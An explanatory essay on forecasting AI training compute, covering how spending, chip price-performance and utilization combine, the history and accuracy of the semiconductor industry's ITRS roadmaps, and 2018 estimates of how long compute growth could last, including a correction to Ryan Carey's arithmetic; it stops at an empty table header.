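# Hardware efficiency and spending growth in forecasts of AI compute

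## Compute, price-performance and spending: how the pieces multiply

In AI research, *compute* means the amount of calculation a computer does or can do. It is one of the main inputs to modern AI, because training a model with more compute has generally produced a better model. Between 1950 and 2010, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as chips were improving. Since 2010, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), it has doubled every five to six months. Chips have improved much more slowly than that, so most of the difference must have come from developers spending more to buy or rent more chips and run them for longer.

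Forecasters disagreed about how long the trend could last. In 2018, OpenAI wrote in *AI and Compute* that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but that the trend could continue for several more years. Others expected it to become unaffordable sooner.

### The terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, and FLOP/s measures how many of these steps a chip performs each second.

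A training run is the single long computation that produces a model. Researchers usually state a model's compute as the FLOP that went into its final version. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI trends, defines it this way. This definition excludes the many smaller experimental runs, sometimes called derisking runs, that developers make before they commit to the final one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released.

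AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known. Price-performance is computing performance per dollar of chip cost, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. It can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Price-performance also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number, since halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second.

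Willingness to spend is the most that a company or government would pay for a training run or a stock of chips, given the return it expects. Forecasters can't observe it directly, and past spending gives only a lower bound. A forecaster who sets a ceiling on it, such as 1% of a country's GDP, therefore can't derive that ceiling from past spending alone.

### From dollars to FLOP

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate the compute of a training run from its hardware as training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization rate. The utilization rate is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical rate for large runs at 30% to 50%.

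Money enters through the price of a chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. The cost of a run is the price per chip-hour times the number of chip-hours. A chip's peak FLOP per hour, over its hourly price, gives peak FLOP per dollar. Putting these together:

> compute of a run = dollars of chip time × peak FLOP per dollar × share of peak achieved

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The run uses 24 million chip-hours and costs $48 million. Each dollar buys half an hour on one chip, which at peak speed is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Doubling the budget, or halving the price of a chip-hour, would double the compute.

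Developers that own their chips pay no hourly rent, so their hourly cost has to be estimated from the purchase price. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) spreads that price over time, assuming that a chip loses value in line with improvements in newer chips, about 28% a year. Under this formula, a new $30,000 chip costs its owner roughly $1.10 per hour of training, excluding servers, networking and electricity.

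This amortized cost is far below the cost of buying the hardware. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million, including energy, and a hardware purchase cost of $800 million. A forecaster who caps spending at $1 billion per run therefore has to specify which cost the cap applies to. By these estimates, GPT-4 reached 80% of that cap on purchase cost but only 4% on amortized cost.

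The length of the run and the company's other uses of its chips sit inside the term "dollars of chip time". Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours they run, and the number of chips is whatever share of its stock the company gives to that one run. So the same identity, from the point of view of an owner, reads:

> compute of a run = company's total peak FLOP/s × share of chips given to the run × length of the run × share of peak achieved

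A company can thus enlarge its biggest training run without buying more chips, by moving chips from experiments or from serving customers, or by letting the run take longer. More chips can also shorten a run of a given size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took two weeks to train, and Epoch AI calculates that Colossus, a data center that xAI built in Memphis, could have done the same work in under two hours.

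But these other terms have limits. Neither the share of chips nor the share of peak can pass 100%. Run length has an economic limit because chips and algorithms keep improving during a run, and beyond a certain length a developer does better to start later with the improved ones. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months. Only the stock of chips can keep growing for long, through more spending or more performance per dollar.

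All of this concerns raw operations, but developers also improve *algorithmic efficiency*, which means they need less compute over time to reach a given level of AI performance. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about 3× a year, with a range from 2× to 6×. If the compute used in a developer's runs grows 4× in a year and its algorithms improve 3×, the effect is the same as 12× growth in compute. The algorithmic gain doesn't require better chips or more spending, so it doesn't belong in forecasts of either. Some engineering work is harder to classify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes optimizations that lower the cost of a run without changing its FLOP count, such as better ways of splitting the work across chips. In the identity these appear mostly as utilization, and the essay tentatively suggests that just keeping utilization high takes a lot of work as chips get faster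 and developers link more of them together.

### Growth rates

Because the terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. Suppose the compute of the largest run grows 4× a year while price-performance grows 1.4× a year and utilization stays the same. These are round but realistic numbers; Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010. Spending must then grow by 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9× a year. After five years the largest run is 1,024 times as big, the product of about 190× from spending and 5.4× from price-performance.

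To say how much of the growth came from each, one takes logarithms, which turn a product into a sum:

> ln 4 = ln 2.86 + ln 1.4
> 1.39 = 1.05 + 0.34

Spending accounts for 1.05 of the 1.39, about three quarters, and price-performance for the other quarter. The split is the same over one year or ten, and in any base of logarithm. These are shares of the logarithm of growth, not of the final compute. With flat spending, the run in the example would have grown 5.4× in five years, about half of one percent of 1,024×.

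Epoch AI has used the same method on the physical ingredients of large runs since 2018. It found that chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and training time 1.53×. In logarithms the number of chips accounts for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. (Chip speed here is FLOP/s per chip, whatever the chip costs, so it is not the same thing as price-performance.)

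People often state growth as a doubling time, which in years is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In the example, compute doubles every 6 months and price-performance every 25 months. The yearly doublings of spending and price-performance add up to those of compute. Compute doubles 2 times a year and price-performance 0.49 times, which leaves 1.51 doublings a year for spending, or one every 8 months. Subtracting the doubling times themselves is an easy mistake. It would give a doubling of spending every 19 months, which is growth of about 1.6× a year, or 9× over five years, when the true figure is 190×.

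Doubling times also make it hard to see how much compute growth depends on the faster-growing factor. If spending in the example stopped growing, the doubling time of compute would rise from 6 months to 25.

### Runs, stocks and sales

"AI compute is growing 3× a year" could refer to the compute used in runs, the compute sold, or the total stock, which have grown at different rates. The figures below for runs and sales come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the figure for the stock comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data.

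| Quantity | What it counts | Unit | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training runs | Operations in the final run of a leading language model | FLOP | 5× a year since 2020 |
| Installed stock | Capacity of all the AI chips in the world | FLOP/s or H100-equivalents | 3.3× a year since 2022 |
| Chips sold per quarter | New capacity that chip designers deliver in three months | H100-equivalents per quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 |

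The H100-equivalent puts different chips on one scale. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The stock of chips is the total of past sales minus retired chips, so it responds slowly to changes in sales. If buyers added 12 units of a 20-unit stock in the past year, and sales stay flat at 12 a year with no retirements, the stock still grows 1.6× in the next year and about 1.4× in the year after. Forecasting that sales will plateau is therefore a much weaker claim than forecasting that the stock will plateau.

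Chips also take time to go from the seller to a working data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the lag is one quarter, about 16 million of those were in operation, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. OpenAI had access to roughly 1.7 million, so even a run using all of its chips would have occupied a small part of the world's stock.

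This is why the largest run could grow faster than the stock for years. With the run growing 5× a year and the stock 3.3×, the run grows about 1.5× a year relative to the stock. Epoch AI finds that run length has been growing 1.4× a year, which could account for most of that difference, though the comparison is rough because the measurements cover different years. Run length and the share of chips both have limits. Once they stop rising, the largest run can grow no faster than the stock its developer can get hold of, unless utilization improves.

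### Two kinds of forecast

Forecasts of price-performance depend on what engineers will be able to build and at what cost. The classic guide is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.4× a year. It is an empirical trend, not a law of physics, and it describes transistor counts rather than speed or price. Extra transistors raise FLOP per dollar only if the chip's price rises more slowly than its transistor count and the chip can power enough of them at once. Designers can also raise performance without adding transistors, by specializing the chip or using shorter number formats.

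Engineering offers little help in forecasting spending. Cottier and colleagues note that whether the cost of a training run is justified depends on how profitable the resulting model is. Managers therefore have to make a judgment about future customers, and they also need somebody to lend or invest the money. Such judgments can change within months. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, far outpacing any yearly gain in price-performance, and spending could fall just as fast.

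Forecasts of price-performance and spending are not independent, because a sudden rise in demand outpaces chip supply and pushes up prices. A new factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and manufacturers expand cautiously for fear of a later crash, as Fortune (2026) reports. If demand lets a seller raise a chip's price from $16,000 to $32,000, price-performance halves, although the chip is the same.

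At the end of 2025, AI chip buyers got an average of about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations times the bits in each number) per dollar, while Google's TPU v6e offered 3.6 × 10¹². Epoch AI attributes the low average partly to Nvidia's relatively high margin. Part of the gap comes from accounting, though, because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. The rental price of a GPU-hour also rose about 30% in early 2026, and at the higher price a fixed budget buys 23% less compute.

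Changes in chip prices complicate the scoring of old forecasts. If a seller doubles its price and buyers still buy the same number of chips, spending doubles, price-performance halves, and the training run's compute stays the same. A forecaster who didn't foresee the demand would have underestimated spending and overestimated price-performance, but could still have been about right on compute.

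## Chip roadmaps and the expected end of Moore's law, 1999 to 2017

From 1999 the chip industry published its own hardware forecasts in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), whose tables gave yearly values for the size, speed, voltage and cost of transistors up to 15 years ahead. The last edition, dated 2015, came out in 2016, and the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) then replaced it. Although expert engineers wrote the ITRS, its early editions underestimated how quickly features would shrink, and the 2001 edition overestimated the clock speeds of 2016 about sevenfold.

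### Targets and predictions

The roadmaps began in the United States. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, trace them to workshops held in 1987 by planners at SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium. In 1992 Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder behind Moore's law, chaired a workshop where about 200 people looked ahead to 2007. A second edition followed in 1994, with the central assumption that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on what a slowdown would look like, so the organizers kept the assumption.

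Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the roadmap in 1998, and the first international edition appeared a year later. Working groups of engineers from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories wrote the chapters. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, who helped write the 2001 edition, count 839 contributing experts in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2002).

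It is unclear whether the roadmaps' numbers were forecasts. The foreword of ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2001 Edition, Executive Summary* (2001) says that the document "predicts the main trends" in the industry over 15 years. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2009 Edition, Executive Summary* (2009) instead describes the work as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to show where research should focus. The roadmap groups started by asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law, then filled in the values that the law required.

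Colors in the tables showed the writers' confidence in each number. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to manufacture what the number required. In 2009 the committee explained that the industry might reach a red number late, or might never reach it because a workaround made it irrelevant or progress ended. The committee called it "a serious mistake" to treat red numbers as certain.

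This makes the roadmap hard to score. Almost no outcome could refute a red number. A projection that came true is also hard to interpret, because companies measured themselves against the roadmap, and the committee accepted that it was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy. But people outside the industry used the numbers as forecasts. The source note to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* lists measured data for 1976 to 1999 and uses the ITRS projections as the data for 2001 to 2016. It mattered to readers of that chart whether the projections came true, regardless of their color in the original table.

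### Feature size and the Red Brick Wall

The roadmap measured each generation of chips, or "node", by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next in the tightest wiring. Each new node's half-pitch was about 0.7 times the previous one's, so the same circuit took about half the area. Memory chips had the tightest wiring, so their half-pitch defined the node.

The 1994 edition of the semiconductor roadmap forecast features of 70 nanometers (nm) in 2010. The 1999 edition forecast 70 nm in 2008 and 50 nm in 2011, which implies about 56 nm for 2010. The 2001 edition forecast 45 nm for 2010, as did the 2009 edition, published only a year before that date. By that measure, the 1994 and 1999 editions were too cautious and the 2001 edition was about right. The 2001 edition's forecast of 22 nm for 2016 was also close for memory, since ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap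 for Semiconductors 2.0, 2015 Edition, More Moore* (2015) expected 20 nm memory chips by 2017.

The early editions predicted new nodes too late because they assumed one every three years, while the industry was introducing one every two. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000) shows the committee revising its dates. In the 1999 edition, it had brought the 180 nm node forward a year, to 1999, and kept 130 nm in 2002. A year later, it brought 130 nm forward to 2001. Both times it assumed that the three-year cycle would resume afterwards, and after 2001 it did.

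For gate length, the distance current travels through a transistor, the 2001 edition was instead too optimistic. It forecast 18 nm for processors in 2010 and 9 nm in 2016. By 2009 the committee had changed those figures to 27 nm and 15.3 nm.

Comparing the roadmap with the names of commercial chip generations makes it look more cautious than it was. Intel began selling "22 nm" processors in 2012, four years before the 2001 edition's date for 22 nm, but the half-pitch of those chips was about 40 nm. EDACafe (2020) reported a complaint in the IRDS that, because of marketing pressure, the names had not matched any measurement since the 1990s. By the old definition, the industry was barely in an 18 nm generation in 2020, the year the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass-producing its "5 nm" chips.

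The roadmap's best-known warning came in 1999, when the committee saw so many red cells around 2005 that it described a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further scaling by that year. In 2001 it changed the date to 2003. Kahng (2002), one of the 2001 edition's writers, proposed an alternative definition of a red brick in a set of slides, as something that required billions of dollars of research and development.

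That definition has held up better than the warning. One of the problems was the insulating layer under the gate, which was becoming so thin that electrons would tunnel through it. Engineers had been working on thicker layers of other materials since the mid-1990s. The 2001 roadmap estimated that low-power chips might need such a material by around 2005, and Intel first sold chips with one in 2007. Features kept shrinking through 2003 and 2005, so both dates for the wall were wrong as forecasts about size.

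### Clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it can take per second, measured in billions (gigahertz, or GHz). In the roadmap editions up to 2000, the projected frequency doubled with each generation. Faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and splitting the work into shorter steps contributed another 1.4. In 2001 the working groups concluded that the gains from shorter steps were running out, because each step carries a fixed overhead and very short clock pulses are hard to generate. From 2005 on they kept only the growth from faster transistors, about 17% a year.

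Even that was far too high. The table compares the 2001 forecast with fast Intel desktop processors of each year. The 2007 edition started from 4.7 GHz in 2007 and cut the growth rate to about 8%. The middle column extends this rate forward.

| Year | Forecast in the 2001 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition's starting point plus 8% a year (GHz) | Intel desktop processor (GHz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
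| 2001 | 1.7 | | 2.0 (Pentium 4) |
| 2003 | 3.1 | | 3.2 (Pentium 4) |
| 2005 | 5.2 | | 3.8 (Pentium 4) |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 3.3 (Core i7-980X) |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.4 | 4.0 (Core i7-6700K) |

Choosing a different chip would not change the comparison much. The later Intel processors could run a few tenths of a GHz faster in short bursts, and IBM sold a mainframe in 2010 whose processors ran at 5.2 GHz, still less than half the forecast.

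The 2001 roadmap's clock speed forecasts were close until 2003, but its figure for 2005 was more than a third too high. The 1999 edition had forecast 4.15 GHz for 2005, as Design And Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported. That was only 9% above what Intel sold. In 2001, chipmakers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 edition had given for that year, and the working groups responded to the rapid progress by raising their figure for 2005, shortly before the progress stopped.

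The 2003 and 2005 editions kept the 17% rate. The roadmap cut the rate to 8% in 2007 and to about 4% in the 2011 edition, although by then it had also changed how it measured frequency. The clock speed of Intel's desktop chips in the table grew by less than 1% a year between 2005 and 2016.

### Why the clocks stopped

A transistor in a processor is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through the channel underneath. Each time a circuit switches, it has to charge or discharge a small capacitance, and the energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. The power of one transistor is therefore roughly:

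> switching power = capacitance × voltage² × switches per second

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, the capacitance falls to 0.7 of its previous value, the square of the voltage falls to about half, and the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast. Power is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so each transistor uses about half the power. It also takes up half the area, so the power per square millimeter stays the same. A chip of the same size can then have twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, without getting hotter. This is called Dennard scaling, and it was the source of the 17% a year, since a 1.4× speedup every two years or so is 17% to 19% a year.

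The rule works only as long as the voltage keeps falling, and leakage limited how far it could fall. A transistor with no voltage on its gate should be off, but a few electrons always have enough heat energy to cross the channel. Below the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor properly turns on, the current at room temperature drops by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. This limit comes from thermal physics and is the same for transistors of any size. Lowering the threshold of an ideal transistor by 120 millivolts therefore raises its leakage a hundredfold. This hardly mattered in the 1970s, when thresholds were high and chips had few transistors, though Dennard and colleagues noted in their original paper that this behavior would not scale. Once chips had hundreds of millions of transistors, leakage, which uses power even when a chip is idle, became a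 large share of total power.

Designers therefore stopped lowering the threshold voltage. They couldn't keep lowering the supply voltage either, because a transistor switches quickly only if the supply is well above the threshold. The 2001 edition of the ITRS projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.1 V in 2001 to 0.5 V in 2013 and 0.4 V in 2016. The 2015 edition still described 0.6 V as a region that designers had yet to reach, and dated the era of Dennard scaling to the years before the 130 nm node.

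Once the voltage stops falling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size still lowers its capacitance to 0.7 times the previous value. But a clock running 1.4 times as fast cancels this, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so power per square millimeter doubles with each generation and is 32 times as high after five.

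No chip can get rid of that much heat at a reasonable price. The 2001 edition had allowed the maximum power of a fast processor to rise from 130 W in 2001 to 288 W in 2016. But by 2007, the committee noted, manufacturers had settled at about 120 W because of the cost of packaging and cooling and the effect of heat on reliability. Under a fixed power limit, a chip with a higher clock speed can run fewer transistors at once, so designers stopped raising the clock speed and used the additional transistors for more processor cores running in parallel. Power was still tight, because even at a constant clock speed each generation needs 1.4 times as much power per square millimeter as the last. According to the 2015 edition, a fixed power budget limits how many of a chip's circuits can work at once.

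In 2001, Allan and colleagues warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits by a factor of more than 25 by the end of the roadmap's period, yet a table in the same article gives a clock frequency of 28.8 GHz for 2016. Power became an explicit limit in the roadmap's model of clock frequency only in 2007, two or three years after Intel's clocks had stopped rising. The sharp cut to the clock forecasts in that edition suggests that the earlier numbers were what Moore's law seemed to need, and that nobody had lowered them to fit the power budget.

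Slower clocks hurt neural networks less than they hurt most software, because a chip can do many of a network's multiplications at the same time.

### The end of shrinking in 2021

The last ITRS got more attention than any before it because it gave a date for the end of transistor shrinking. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (July 2016) reported the ITRS forecast that making silicon transistors smaller would no longer be economically efficient after 2021, and took this as an admission that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt". The previous ITRS had forecast that shrinking would continue until at least 2028, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016).

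The 2009 roadmap forecast that the gate length of processor transistors would shrink from 29 nm that year to 17 nm in 2015, 9.7 nm in 2021 and 7.4 nm in 2024. The 2015 edition predicted that geometry would leave no room for further reduction soon after 2020. In the finFET transistors of the time, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. A shorter gate has less control over the current, so the fin has to be thinner, and a very thin fin conducts badly. The electrical contacts also need space between one gate and the next. At gate lengths below about 10 nm, electrons start to tunnel directly from one end of the channel to the other, which makes the transistor hard to turn off. The 2015 edition forecast that manufacturers would move to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely, and later perhaps stack layers of transistors.

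Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) separated the end of transistor shrinking from the end of growth in transistor density, a distinction missing from many headlines. Manufacturers might stop making transistors smaller and still fit more into each square millimeter by layering them vertically.

Ten years later, the part about gate length looks right, or even too optimistic. Manufacturers seldom publish the figure, but estimates are usually around 20 nm for leading processors in 2015 and in the mid-teens for the newest ones in 2026. Nobody mass-produces logic chips with the 9.7 nm gates that the 2009 edition forecast for 2021. Gate-all-around transistors arrived somewhat late, with Samsung starting production in 2022 and TSMC in 2025.

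Transistor density kept growing, though. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimeters, or about 25 million per square millimeter. The H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814 square millimeters, or 98 million. Density thus grew by a factor of 3.9 in six years, doubling every three years instead of every two. TSMC has since introduced two further generations, in 2022 and 2025, each denser than the last. Manufacturers increased density mainly by moving transistors and their wiring closer together and redesigning the standard building blocks of circuits to take up less space. Stacking transistors in layers contributed little and was still in development in 2026. Moore's law had slowed by 2021 but not stopped, so anyone who read the forecast about gates as a forecast about chips would have been badly wrong.

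### From components to computation per dollar

Forecasts of AI compute depend on computation per dollar. The ITRS did not forecast this directly, but a reader could have estimated it from two rows of the 2001 table. The cost of a transistor in a high-performance processor falls from 97 to 0.54 millionths of a cent between 2001 and 2016, so transistors per dollar grow 1.41× a year. Clock speed rises from 1.7 to 28.8 GHz over the same period, or 1.21× a year. If computation is proportional to transistor count times clock speed, computation per dollar grows about 1.7× a year, or tenfold every 4.3 years.

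The 2001 roadmap's projection was close to the historical trend. In *Trends in the cost of computing*, the research group AI Impacts reviewed several efforts to measure that trend. In one dataset, the price of a given amount of computing speed had fallen tenfold about every four years for half a century. The roadmap therefore gave readers no reason to expect a break from the trend.

In November 2017, AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* reported that the price of the cheapest available computing was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every 4 years over the past quarter century. It found no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017, so the slowdown seemed to have started before the data began.

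AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* explains that long-run charts can tolerate an error of several orders of magnitude in a single point, because the whole trend covers ten or fifteen, but a study of a few recent years needs more accurate data. The group used two sources, Wikipedia's figures for the theoretical performance of GPUs and results from a commercial benchmark called Passmark, and considered neither perfect. Over six years, the old trend would have made computing about 32 times cheaper, while the new one makes it 2.4 to 4 times cheaper. Only a large and consistent error in the prices could hide a difference of that size.

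Stalled clock speeds explain only part of the slowdown. Even without any growth in clock speed, the transistor costs projected in the 2001 edition would have given a tenfold gain every 6.7 years. Transistor costs must also have fallen more slowly than planned, or chip sellers must have kept more of the savings. The roadmap's later targets fit the first explanation. The 2015 target was to halve the area of a circuit every two to three years while the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, rose by up to 25%. That makes each transistor about 37% cheaper per generation, or ten times cheaper every 10 to 15 years, almost exactly the range AI Impacts found.

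The agreement is partly luck, since the calculation leaves out any gain in speed and any change in sellers' margins. Still, it shows how a roadmap could be nearly right about a component and mislead readers about computation per dollar. The 2001 half-pitch forecast was good, but a forecast of computation per dollar that relied on it would have failed, because the gains also depended on voltage, clock speed and manufacturing cost. The 2015 gate-length forecast was also good, but it could have led a reader to expect too little progress. HPCwire quoted Tom Conte, a computer engineer who co-led an IEEE initiative on rethinking computing, as saying that since 2005 the industry had been getting more transistors that were "not all that much better". That left open what designers could do with the extra transistors, and MIT Technology Review, in its report on the end of shrinking, expected them to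 specialize chips for tasks such as artificial intelligence.

The AI Impacts study missed much of the later improvement in AI chips, because it counted operations on 32-bit numbers and the chips gained a good deal from shorter formats. In 2018, though, it was the most careful recent estimate available, and people used it to work out how long AI compute could keep growing. By its estimate, chips improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which is only 15% to 26% a year, so nearly all the growth they were trying to extrapolate would have to come from spending.

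## The 2018 estimates of how long compute growth could last

In May 2018, OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the largest training runs were using 300,000 times as much compute as in 2012. In June, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Congress to expect five more years of growth at that speed. In July, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years. In December, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the growth might be a reason for pessimism about AI, because recent progress had taken far more compute than people had realized.

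### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI measured the compute used in single training runs, rather than the speed of individual chips or the size of data centers, because it thought the compute behind one model was the best guide to how powerful the best models were. It chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had been published with enough detail for an estimate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of results as 15. The unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

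When a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI estimated the compute used in a training run by counting the operations the network needed for one training example and multiplying by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, OpenAI estimated it from the hardware, assuming that the GPUs ran at about a third of their peak speed.

It worked out AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 that begins the trend, both ways. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion add-multiply steps to process one image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network, because the computer also has to work backward through it to find out how to adjust it. AlexNet's creators put 1.2 million images through it 90 times, so the first method gives:

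> 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's own total was 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it used less rounded inputs. For the second method, the AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s:

> 2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% more than OpenAI got by counting operations. For four other models that OpenAI estimated both ways, the results differed by roughly 10% to 40%. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep. If it had overestimated the last run threefold, compute would have grown 100,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of the 3.4 OpenAI reported.

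The choice of systems matters more. Sevilla and colleagues studied 31 models from the same period and found that compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's estimate. When they excluded seven unusually large runs, starting with the first version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2015, the doubling time for the other 24 was 4.5 months. They suspect that large companies began a separate trend around then by spending much more than earlier projects, though they are not confident about the distinction. The last point in OpenAI's 300,000-fold comparison, AlphaGo Zero of October 2017, belongs to the group of unusually large runs, so extrapolations from it started from an exceptional project.

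### More chips and more money

Better hardware contributed to the trend, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. For example, its appendix lists Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, as using 800 GPUs for 28 days. The project used 400 times as many GPUs as AlexNet, each 2.7 times as fast, for 5 times as long, which comes to about 5,400 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, the number of GPUs accounts for 70% of the increase, the longer run for 19% and the faster chips for 11%.

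Between 2014 and 2016, the largest projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought little benefit because of how the training methods divided up the work. Newer methods could use more GPUs effectively, at least for some applications. The budget became the main constraint only once researchers knew how to use thousands of chips, and by 2018 nobody had much experience of what companies would pay.

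OpenAI thought compute growth could last "several more years" if there was enough economic incentive. It believed the hardware used for the largest training runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Most neural-network compute at the time went to inference, which means running finished models for users, and companies could switch chips from inference to training. Startups were also developing AI-specific chips. The world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away".

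If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, the largest training run would have needed the whole world's hardware budget in about seven years, even with chips getting cheaper at the fastest rate anyone then thought likely. Spending on hardware for the largest run would have risen 200,000-fold, from $5 million to $1 trillion.

### Carey's calculation

Carey wanted to know when the largest run would cost more than anyone could pay. He started from a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure that he and Brockman both used that summer. This is tenfold growth every 0.969 years:

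> 3.5 months ÷ log₁₀ 2 = 11.6 months = 0.969 years

Falling computing prices offset part of the cost of larger runs. Based on AI Impacts' price studies, Carey assumed that the price of computation falls tenfold every 4 years (the long-run trend) to 12 years (the recent trend). He subtracted this rate of decline from the growth rate of compute and found that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

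Carey then estimated the cost of the largest run at the time, AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the company trained it on hardware that cost as much as $35 million and was also used for other projects, so Carey estimated $10 million to $30 million. Renting the chips for the final run at Google's public price would also have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, which would put the whole project, including experiments, at $3 million to $10 million. He settled on $10 million.

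He based his spending limits on the largest private and public budgets. Amazon and Google had each spent around $20 billion on research and development in 2017, so he assumed that no private experiment could cost more than that. By his figures, the US government had spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% on NASA at the peak of the Apollo program. He therefore assumed that it could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one AI experiment.

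The time left is the number of tenfold increases between the starting cost and each ceiling, multiplied by the years each increase takes. There are 3.3 tenfold increases between $10 million and $20 billion, and 4.3 between $10 million and $200 billion. Carey estimated roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years for companies and 5 to 6 for the government. He added 3 to 4 years in case new hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper than the usual trend would, which is how he reached the 10 years in his conclusion. Keeping the trend going for much more than a decade would require the economy to grow tenfold every year.

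### An error in the arithmetic

Carey's footnotes contain a mistake similar to subtracting doubling times instead of growth rates. His formula for the slower price trend was:

> 1 ÷ (0.969 − 1/12) = 1.13 years

The 0.969 is the number of years per tenfold increase, while 1/12 is the number of tenfold increases per year, so he subtracted one kind of quantity from its reciprocal. The correct formula is:

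> 1 ÷ (1/0.969 − 1/12) = 1.05 years

For the faster price trend, the result changes from 1.39 to 1.28 years. The table carries the correction through to the ceilings.

| Years until the trend reaches the limit | Carey's formula | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
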